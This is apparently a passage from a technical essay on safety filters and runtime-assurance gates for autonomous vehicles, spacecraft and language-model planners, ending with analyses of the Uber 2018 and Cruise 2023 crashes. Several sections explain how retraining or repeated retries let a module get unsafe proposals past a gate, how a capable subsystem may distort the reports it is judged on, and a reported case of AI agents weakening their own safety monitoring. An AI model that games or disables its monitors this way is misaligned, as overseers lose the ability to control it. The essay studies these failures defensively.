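A ranking always produces an action if the top constraint can be met, but it does not guarantee that the lower-ranked constraints will be met. Like other strict rankings, it also takes no account of how badly each constraint is broken.

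### Relaxing them with penalties

The filter can instead allow violations but charge for them. Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, write the problem as minimizing

‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² + Σ *w*ᵢδᵢ²

where δᵢ is the amount by which the filter relaxes constraint *i*, known as a slack variable, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that constraint. They give large weights to the constraints that the filter may relax, so that it does so only when necessary.

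With large and equal weights, the vehicle moves at 0.5 m/s and misses each condition by 0.3. If the wall's weight is nine times the truck's, the speed is 0.26 m/s. The weights therefore determine how far the vehicle misses each condition, and they need a common scale, just as summed Q-values do.

Penalties also weaken constraints that conflict with nothing. Suppose the truck is gone, the task module proposes 1 m/s, and the wall constraint has a weight of 100. The filter balances the penalty against the cost of overruling the task module and chooses

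*u* = (1 + 100*h*)/101

At the wall, where *h* is zero, the vehicle is still moving at about 0.01 m/s, so it hits the wall. A larger weight reduces the impact speed, but not to zero. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes the general point that slack variables keep the problem solvable but no longer ensure that the resulting action is safe.

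A sensible compromise is to relax only the constraints that the spacecraft can break without failing its mission. McQuinn and colleagues relaxed the requirement to stay in contact with a ground station. The remaining constraints are still guaranteed to hold, as long as they don't conflict with one another.

Relaxation makes oversight easier because the filter computes at every step how far it has relaxed each constraint, so engineers can record the conflict just by storing these numbers. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues designed a timeline to show operators when and why the filter intervened, but left tests of the interface to later work. In their mock-up, one entry gives the reason for an intervention as keeping a minimum distance from another spacecraft. An entry like that would not show whether the filter had relaxed another constraint to keep that distance.

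### Checking compatibility beforehand

Designers can also try to prove that the constraints never conflict. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible in a given state if at least one action satisfies them all. To test this, they multiply each constraint by a nonnegative number and add the results. If some choice of numbers makes the action cancel out and leaves a negative remainder, the constraints are incompatible.

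For the wall and the truck, the conditions are 0.2 − *u* ≥ 0 and *u* − 0.8 ≥ 0. Adding them gives −0.6 ≥ 0, which is false, so no speed satisfies both. If the truck were parked at 9.6, its condition would be *u* + 0.2 ≥ 0 and the sum would be 0.4 ≥ 0, which is true, so some speeds would satisfy both. Cohen and colleagues prove that the conditions are generally compatible for a fixed lower and a fixed upper limit on the same quantity, and for several such pairs if the machine can control each quantity independently. Their result doesn't cover the moving truck or account for limits on the strength of motors and brakes.

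Work from 2026 fills in parts of this gap.

- *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* gives exact conditions for cases in which several constraints limit the same direction of action from opposite sides, as the wall and the truck do. It mainly covers machines that linear equations can describe.
- *SafeSpace* combines the safe sets of several backup controllers under limits on the available actions. If every state in the combined set has an action that meets all the conditions, some controller can keep the machine inside it.
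- *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* takes a simpler route and shows that one default input, zero, satisfies all three of its constraints. The filter then always has at least one action to choose. In front of the truck there is no such default, because standing still breaks the truck constraint.

Checking in advance keeps the guarantee for every constraint but restricts the vehicle's movement. To make the wall and truck constraints compatible, designers would have to treat the space between a wall and a moving truck as unsafe. If a truck could appear at any time, the vehicle could never park facing a wall.

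*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) runs the check during operation. At each step it calculates how close the current constraints are to conflict, predicts this margin one step ahead and chooses the task command accordingly. In the example with α = 1, the range of permitted speeds is 2 m/s wide when the truck is 3 metres from the wall and disappears at 1 metre. A vehicle that could steer would have two seconds to leave the gap if it reacted as the range shrank rather than at the last step.

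### Shielding: the same idea for discrete actions

The optimization needs actions that can vary by small amounts. A delivery robot that can only drive on, take the detour or dock has no action "closest" to driving on. In reinforcement learning, a filter for such choices is called a shield. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "preemptive shielding" for the version that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the shield removes driving on, the deliver module takes the detour because it gives that the highest Q-value of the remaining actions.

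Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "next". For example, a rule might require the robot to reach the dock within three moves whenever the low-battery warning comes on.

To build the shield, a program lists every combination of the robot's position and the state of the warning. It deletes the combinations that break the rule, then repeatedly deletes those in which every action could lead to a deleted combination, until there are no more to delete. When the robot is operating, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining combination.

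The robot therefore has to stay within three moves of the dock even while the warning is off. At four moves it would not have broken the rule yet, but it could no longer obey it if the warning came on.

If the program checks all the rules together, it also finds conflicts between them. Suppose a second rule forbids the robot from crossing a street while a pedestrian is on the crossing, and the dock is on the other side. A pedestrian who lingers could make it impossible to obey both rules, so the program deletes every position across the street from the dock. If it also deletes the robot's starting position, no shield exists for these rules, and the designers find out before the robot moves.

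This thoroughness takes a lot of computation. A map of 400 squares has 1,600 combinations of position and warning state, because the warning can be off, or on with three, two or one moves left. Tracking one pedestrian's position raises this to 640,000, and tracking a second pedestrian raises it to 256 million. Hamilton and colleagues studied switching and optimizing filters instead, partly because these scale better.

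## Whether a safety gate can be certified apart from the module it guards

A safety gate is a component that accepts, alters or rejects another module's proposals on safety grounds. Examples are the decision module in a Simplex system and the filter on a docking spacecraft. The Simplex design did not settle whether the same proof would still hold if a company retrained the module behind such a gate.

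Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety gate can be certified apart from the module it guards. A gate has this property, which they call separation, if the limit on the risk of a safety violation stays the same whatever module makes the proposals, even one that changes mid-trip or is designed to get past the gate. A worse module would trigger the backup controller more often, but it would not raise that limit.

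### Why a low error rate is not enough

Engineers often certify a gate by testing it on one proposal at a time and showing that it rarely admits an unsafe one. Suppose the gate admits 10 of the 1,000 unsafe proposals possible in some situation. If a module picks among the 1,000 at random, the gate admits 1 percent of the module's picks.

Suppose training rewarded the module only when the gate admitted its proposal, until each of those 10 became 100 times as likely as each of the other 990. The gate would then admit 1,000/1,990 of the module's unsafe proposals, or about 50 percent, and with more of this training the share could approach 100 percent. The gate itself would be unchanged, and repeating the original test would still give 1 percent. The module needs no information about the gate's weaknesses, because the reward alone makes it more likely to produce the unsafe proposals that the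 gate admits.

Retrying has a similar effect without any training. Many planners submit another proposal after a rejection, or generate several and use the best one that passes. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a gate wrongly admits each unsafe proposal with a probability of 5 percent. If all the proposals are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

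1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

If a gate errs on 5 percent of proposals and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40 percent over 10 proposals and 92 percent over 50. If the gate errs on either all the proposals or none of them, the chance stays at 5 percent however many times the module retries. If no two errors can occur together, an error is certain within 20 proposals.

*Embedded Agency*, a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimizes for it. It also describes a way to limit the damage, which is for the agent to pick at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of a trusted set of options. If the average error over the whole set is *c*, the expected error of the pick is at most *c*/*f*. For the gate, *c* is 1 percent, so a module that picks from the top tenth of the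 unsafe proposals gets at most 10 percent of its picks through, and one that picks from the top hundredth may get all of them through. Engineers could therefore keep some guarantee by limiting how selective the module is, but companies usually retrain a module to make it more selective.

### Certifying the whole set of actions

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to certify a set of actions instead of individual proposals. An action is viable if it keeps the machine within its safety rules and leaves the backup controller able to take over. At each step, the gate calculates a set of permitted actions from its own observations. If the module's proposal is in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

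If the gate allows only viable actions, the module cannot choose a dangerous one. If the allowed set contains even one nonviable action, some possible module would choose it. The worst-case risk over all modules therefore equals the probability that the set contains a nonviable action.

The gate has to build this set from imperfect measurements. The vehicle in the braking example needed 11.41 metres to accelerate for one more step and still stop. If its sensors place the wall between 11 and 13 metres away, the gate leaves acceleration out of the set, because the wall might be at 11 metres. If better sensors narrow the range to between 11.8 and 12.2 metres, the gate can permit it. Poor sensors therefore reduce performance without making the vehicle less safe, as long as the true distance is within the range.

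For a whole trip, the risk of a violation is at most

Γ + Σ *ε*ₜ + η

Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the estimated range. *ε*ₜ is the chance that, at step *t*, the gate permits an action that isn't viable throughout that range. The last term, η, is the risk that the proof of the backup controller doesn't rule out, and none of the terms depends on the module.

The middle term grows quickly. At ten steps a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps, so an *ε*ₜ of one in 10,000 at each step adds up to 3.6. A limit above 1 is useless. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation that never goes beyond what the range supports, which makes every *ε*ₜ zero.

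The limit on the total risk holds only under certain conditions:

- The module has no way to reach the motors except through the gate, and nothing it outputs can loosen the check. A rule that waived the check whenever the module reported high confidence would violate this.
- Engineers have proved in advance that the machine stays safe if it takes only viable actions or hands over to the backup.
- The estimated range is reliable for every module. If engineers measured its reliability on trips driven by the old module, a new one may drive at speeds or in places where the estimates are worse.

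Companies cannot assume the first condition holds. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

Simplex meets the conditions if its measurements are perfect and the advanced controller makes one proposal per step. Barrier filters also meet them if their measurements are perfect and their model of the machine is accurate, because their constraints already define a set of permitted actions.

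When measurements are poor, no gate can be both reliable and permissive. Suppose glare makes it hard for the delivery robot's camera to distinguish an empty crossing from one with a pedestrian on it. Let β be the chance that the gate forbids driving on when the crossing is empty, and α the chance that it permits a nonviable action when someone is there. Let δ measure how well the camera distinguishes the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

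α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.2 and the company insists that the robot be allowed to cross 95 percent of the time when the crossing is empty, α is at least 0.75. The gate can avoid this by permitting only actions safe in both situations, such as waiting. Otherwise it has to hand over to the backup, or the designers have to rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example with a fence.

Wan and colleagues prove these results and illustrate them with calculations, but they do not test a gate on a machine. Their theorem also assumes a single gate, so it doesn't cover the spacecraft with separate filters for its thrust, rotation and robotic arm.

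### Agents that depend on their filter

A separate gate protects a machine only while the gate is running. Hamilton and colleagues tested what happens when an agent runs without the filter it trained with. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Each trained agent then attempted its task 100 times with a filter and 100 times without one.

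The table gives the success rates for agents that learned two-dimensional docking with PPO, the training method from the cat-shelter experiment. The craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The switching filter simulated a backup trajectory, and the adjusting filter used a barrier formula.

| Training | Switching filter on | Off | Adjusting filter on | Off |
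|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 61% | 37% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 91% | 93% | 68% | 69% |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 96% | 23% |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 93% | 80% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on a filter, and that a small penalty for each intervention makes this less likely. In three dimensions, agents trained with the switching filter and the penalty docked 89 percent of the time with the filter and 92 percent without it.

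The drop in success alone doesn't show that training with a filter caused the dependence, because agents that had never trained with one also went from 73 to 27 percent success when the switching filter was off. The results for the adjusting filter are stronger evidence, because success fell much further for agents that had trained with it than for those that hadn't. Chance also mattered a great deal, since four groups of agents trained without a filter or penalty, apparently under the same settings, succeeded between 20 and 47 percent of the time with no filter on.

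An agent can also depend on its filter even when its success rate barely changes without it. With another switching filter, based on an explicit formula, agents trained without a penalty docked 85 percent of the time with the filter and 83 percent without it. But without it they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. Agents trained with the penalty did so in about one step per attempt.

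If a company relies on the module and the gate as two layers of protection, a change in the module matters even when the gate works as well as before. Suppose the module makes an unsafe proposal once in 10,000 steps and the gate misses one in 100 of these proposals, so that one step in a million is unsafe. If retraining behind the gate raises the module's rate to one in 10 steps and the gate still misses one in 100 unsafe proposals, one step in 1,000 is unsafe.

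Later work mostly accepts the dependence and keeps the filter on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may perform badly without its filter, but says this is not a problem if the filter stays on in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an ideal filter, which prevents all unsafe actions while restricting the agent as little as possible, does not reduce long-run performance. It recommends using the same filter in training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), in which robots learn to avoid needless overrides, recommends the same.

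An experiment in *FAITH* (2026) comes closer to testing separation by freezing a learned filter and training a new policy through it. The combination was safe 99.98 percent of the time in one environment and 100 percent in the other. The result is encouraging but covers only policies from one training method, whereas separation requires it to hold for the worst possible module.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies to reproduce a safety filter's corrections so that the filter can be removed. Without this training, one type of policy collided in 98.3 percent of episodes after the researchers removed the filter. Policies that received the training had no collisions with three agents, the number they had trained with, but collided in 2 to 13 percent of episodes with 16 agents. A policy that has learned its filter's corrections may therefore still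 need the filter in unfamiliar situations.

### Retraining after an override

A gate's interventions can also serve as training data. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add retraining to a Simplex system whose advanced controller is a neural network. After an override:

1. While the backup drives, the network keeps making proposals, which the machine does not carry out.
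2. A simulation calculates where each proposal would have led one step later. The network receives a large penalty if the backup could not have recovered from there, and an ordinary reward for performance otherwise.
3. The network regains control once the machine is well inside the recoverable region, or once a simulation predicts no further override in the near future.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Overrides occurred in 456 of 10,000 runs and led to about 71,000 updates of the network. They then ran the old and new networks without the backup from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable proposal fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped much less, probably because few of those samples came from situations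 where the network was making mistakes.

The penalty was essential. In a separate pendulum test, networks that trained on the backup's corrections instead of their own rejected actions made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that trained with penalties made none. Hamilton and colleagues found much the same in docking, where agents that trained on corrected actions with PPO almost never succeeded. A network that trains only on safe actions gets no direct information about which actions are unsafe.

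Even so, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the backup's actions because this requires no simulation. The retraining also reuses samples from the original training, which may supply the missing examples of bad actions.

Retraining of this kind favours whatever the decision module accepts, as in the example with 1,000 unsafe proposals. This did no harm in the rover tests, where the decision module had an accurate model of the simulated rover. On a wet road, a decision module that assumes dry brakes would accept some braking that starts too late, and retraining could make the network propose it more often. Overrides would become rarer whether or not the decision module's model was accurate, so engineers would need a separate measurement, such as how close the vehicle came to obstacles, to find out whether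 the network had become safer.

### When one part becomes too capable

*Embedded Agency* calls the general problem subsystem alignment, which means ensuring that an agent's parts do not work against each other or optimize for unintended goals. In one example, one part of an agent forms beliefs about the world, and another part acts and uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the part that forms beliefs, it may score well more easily by distorting the beliefs than by improving the world.

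The same can happen with any subgoal. The delivery company wants the deliver module to bring parcels to customers safely. But if the module's reward depends on what the robot's other components report, hard optimization may produce a module that is good at obtaining favourable reports. Demski and Garrabrant concede that it isn't particularly realistic to treat such parts as separate agents with their own goals, but the argument doesn't depend on that assumption, since ordinary reward was enough to favour the gate's 10 mistakes.

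One recommendation is to use designs that are robust to relative scale, meaning they do not rely on an agent's parts being similarly capable. A gate proven sound for every action it permits has this property, because the proof already covers the most capable module possible. A low error rate on test proposals is not enough, because the old test results gradually stop applying if a company repeatedly improves the module without updating the gate.

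### Language-model planners behind gates

A growing number of robots and computer systems use a language model as a planner, which turns an instruction into a series of steps. NASA researchers have listed what a monitor needs in order to be useful in aviation, and the list is a good test for gates on such planners. According to Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, engineers must be able to:

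- specify clearly the safety properties to monitor;
- build monitors that are independent of the system and interfere with it as little as possible;
- demonstrate that the monitors check those properties correctly;
- assure the monitors and their architecture by conventional means;
- assure the monitors to a higher level than the system they monitor.

There must also be an equally well-assured action that brings the system back to safety when a monitor detects a problem.

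A conventional program can meet these conditions for a narrow property, even if the planner is a large language model. *GARV* (2026) checks a robot's plan using a graph of possible routes, a description of each action's effects and a safety rule. It returns either a certificate or a route that would break the rule. The certificate depends on the graph's accuracy, so a staircase missing from the graph could make the certificate worthless.

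Most safety requirements are less precise than a list of forbidden routes. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give the example of "maintain a safe distance", which has no exact meaning until someone specifies the circumstances and the uncertainty. They would let language models draft monitors, but would not accept a draft as evidence until an independent tool had checked it.

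Zheng and colleagues also warn about the information that a gate receives. If a learned model omits a pedestrian from its description of the scene, the gate's logic can work correctly and still permit a collision. In this case, the gate can't be certified separately from the model, even if its logic is perfect, because replacing the model changes the gate's input. They would let a company avoid repeating the whole safety argument after an update only if the new component is shown to provide the same guarantees to the rest of the system.

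A gate that is itself a learned model is harder to certify against NASA's list. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes one for agents that manage cloud computing. An agent's change to a firewall can be authorized and technically valid but still be a reckless response to a minor fault. Fixed rules rarely cover such cases, so a panel of language models votes on each proposed change, and models in certain roles can veto it. A conventional program carries out the change only if it has valid signed votes. Engineers can assure that program by conventional means, but they can't assure the models' judgement that way.

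Independence is also hard to achieve. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that a second language model often shares the first one's training background and blind spots. If two models each miss 10 percent of unsafe proposals and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss the same one is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

If two models each err 10 percent of the time, both err together 1 percent of the time when their errors are independent, and 5.5 percent of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second model adds nothing. For this reason, He and Yu require models from different families. They report that a mixed panel approved fewer unsafe changes than a panel of similar models.

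In their test on 500 invented scenarios, a single model approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 percent. The figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a panel's judgement probably matters most. They are also error rates for individual proposals, so they are not enough to certify the gate apart from the module it guards. If each unsafe change had an independent 0.3 percent chance of approval, an agent would have about a 3 percent chance of getting at least one through in 10 attempts and a 26 percent chance in 100.

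Grosvenor and colleagues reject learned gates for consequential safety decisions. In their system, learned models make proposals, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physical model makes the final decision. This design meets NASA's conditions much better where such a model exists, as for satellite orbits, but there is none for judging whether a firewall change is a sensible response to a fault.

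*ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that advise industrial operators, also leaves the decision to an independent evaluator. The evaluator records the first check that a proposal failed, so each rejection has at least one recorded reason. But *ADMITBench* explicitly doesn't claim the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

There may also be no safe way to respond to a rejection. Refusing a firewall change usually leaves a computer system as it was. But when Phan and colleagues applied their design to a simulated artificial pancreas, the backup controller could only switch off the insulin pump. It could not remove insulin the patient had already received, so the gate had to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivered it.

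Time is a further constraint. The panel of language models typically took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds to decide, depending on the level of risk. That is acceptable for most changes to a cloud service, but a vehicle moving at 10 m/s would travel up to 41 metres before the panel decided.

If the gate is learned, the company also has to manage updates to it. If a supplier retrains one of the models on the panel, the 0.3 percent figure no longer applies, and the company has to repeat the tests even if the planner has not changed.

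## Two road accidents: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Arbitration between driving modules has also gone wrong on public roads. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Investigators published records of both cars' decisions, timed to fractions of a second, so readers can identify the rule that settled each conflict and the information it relied on.

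### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had installed its own sensors and driving software in a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across its path from the left, some way from the nearest crosswalk. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

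| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
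| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected her from about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. The car did not brake for her because the software failed to predict that she would walk into its lane. The software based its predictions on an object's label and past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. Someone crossing a road at 1.4 m/s moves far enough in a second to measure easily, but the label changed several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and each change erased the evidence that she was moving.

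The labels were also misleading. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The possible goals Uber had given pedestrians did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Even the correct label would have helped only if the software had kept it long enough to measure her movement.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's lane and that plan no longer worked.

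### A one-second hold on braking

The car now needed to brake hard, and Uber had a special rule for hard braking. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², or about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity. It could change the braking rate by at most 5 m/s² per second. Limiting this rate of change, called jerk, makes a ride smoother.

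If preventing a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began action suppression. For one second, it held back the braking it had planned. In that time it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the hold began. If the hazard was still there when the second was up, one of two rules applied:

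- If the permitted braking could prevent the collision, the car braked, up to the limit.
- If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften a crash.

The first rule could seldom help unless the obstacle moved away or had never been there, because the hold began only when the permitted braking was already too weak, and a second later the car was much closer. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the hold began, and stopping in that distance would have taken steady braking of about 8.4 m/s². When the hold ended, about 3.6 metres remained, and stopping would have taken about 46 m/s², nearly five times the acceleration due to gravity.

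In Tempe the hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had lost about 4 mph since the hold began, mostly because it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

Some illustrative arithmetic separates the effect of the hold from the effect of the smoothness limit. If the car had braked at a steady 7 m/s² from the moment the hold began, its speed at impact would have been

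√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

or about 17 mph. The other calculated figures in the table let the braking build up from zero at a limited rate. All of them ignore the time that real brakes take to respond.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---:|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
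| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |

Removing the hold alone would have made fairly little difference, because the smoothness limit would have kept the braking weak until the car reached her. Uber would have had to relax both rules to make a large difference.

Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would also have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.45 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 0.6 metres in that time. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, the side the pedestrian was walking towards, so even a short delay might have let her get clear.

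### The case for the hold

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the hold because its software, still under development, sometimes detected hazards that did not exist. Braking hard for a false alarm can itself cause a crash. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those followed sudden braking, but the number makes Uber's concern understandable.

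The designers of the F-16's ground collision system also ranked avoiding nuisance above preventing crashes, but their autopilot pulls up hard once a pilot has run out of time. Uber's software left the emergency to the operator without alerting her to it. The NTSB accepted that a brief hold may be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the hold with a rule against braking to soften a crash, which left little protection if the operator failed to act.

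The operator failed to act. She had looked down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

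### Why Volvo's own braking was off

The car came from the factory with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The module that controls the brakes also had no way to assign priority if it received braking commands from both systems.

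The second reason is that the systems had no arbitrator. Two modules could command braking, nobody had designed a rule for combining their commands, and the companies avoided the conflict by disabling one of the modules. The ASTM standard for aircraft requires a common arbitrator in the same situation.

Volvo later simulated how its systems would have responded. Because the woman's exact movements were uncertain, it tried 20 variations of her speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

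These results probably overstate somewhat how well Volvo's system would have worked. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at or slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was supposed to work. But a separate test supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

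The warning alone would have been less useful. The NTSB's analysis implies that a driver had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. A distracted operator who heard a warning at 2.5 seconds would have had only half a second to look up and brake fully, although braking later could still have reduced the impact speed.

The NTSB recognised that Uber had disabled the Volvo systems because of a technical problem, but still criticised the decision because Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing everything it did. Uber's software could not brake as hard as the car's brakes allowed, and it braked hard only when that would prevent a crash.

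### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it had made several changes to the car:

- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should have priority in which circumstances.
- Uber shortened the one-second hold in stages and then removed it.
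- The software could brake hard to soften a crash as well as to prevent one, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

The first change added an arbiter, which the car had lacked. The arrangement resembles, on a smaller scale, the parallel driving stacks in some current cars.

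Uber then replayed the crash in simulation with newer software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It began braking more than four seconds before that time and avoided her. This is encouraging about the new predictions, but it doesn't test the new emergency rules, because the car braked too early for an emergency to arise.

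Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the hold. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. That is a weak test of the original concern, because needless hard braking is likely to be more dangerous at higher speeds and in heavier traffic.

### A rule that anyone at Uber could have read

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, and the rules that held back the braking existed before the trip began. An overseer with access to the design could have asked what the car would do if it could no longer avoid a collision. It was designed to wait a second, sound an alert and slow down gently.

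Uber also had evidence that the situation would arise. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. But the self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. This may explain why nobody connected the operators' experience with the braking rules.

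A log could have helped make that connection. Each hold had a definite start and end, so Uber could have recorded the braking that each hold suppressed and later checked what the object had been. Reviewing these records would have shown how often the hold prevented needless braking and how often it delayed braking for a real hazard.

People outside the company could see much less. Arizona did not require an application from companies that tested with an operator on board. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, encouraged but did not require developers to publish safety assessments. Uber published its assessment in November 2018, after the crash.

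In his US Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt recommended making these assessments mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them. This would have given outsiders a chance to find the hold only if Uber's assessment had described it. The existing federal guidance listed 12 topics to cover, including how a car detects hazards and what it does when its software cannot continue. Sumwalt complained that the guidance gave developers too little instruction on how to meet the safety goals.

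### San Francisco: stop or pull over

A rule for what a car should do after a collision was central to the San Francisco crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that chose the response based on the other road users involved, the part of the car that was hit, and the apparent severity of the collision. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stopped and stayed where it was.

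A car can have good reasons to pull over rather than stop in the road. Tandon (2026) describes incidents in which automated vehicles slowed or stopped and then obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency services and created problems for passengers and pedestrians. Koopman (2024) recounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise had already had disputes with San Francisco over blocked roads and emergency crews. After a light bump from another car, moving to the side of the road is usually sensible. After hitting a person head-on, a car should stay still, because the person may be under it. A rule that treats these cases differently is reasonable if the car can tell them apart.

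### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise commissioned a technical analysis of the crash from the engineering firm Exponent and released it (Cruise, 2024). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Still, the analysis openly describes the software's mistakes, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, draws much harsher conclusions from the same material.

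A Nissan in the lane to the taxi's left hit the woman at about 22 mph. The taxi's software had been tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it planned the taxi's route without accounting for what would follow such a collision. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would have just avoided her, though a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. The taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

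The subsystem then chose the wrong response, step by step:

1. To work out which part of the car had taken the impact, it looked up where the software had last tracked the object.
2. The woman was lying close to the front of the car, where the laser sensors could barely detect her. They picked up only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the recorded position was too far to the side.
3. The subsystem classed the collision as a side impact. This counted as less severe than a frontal one, so it selected a pullover instead of an emergency stop.
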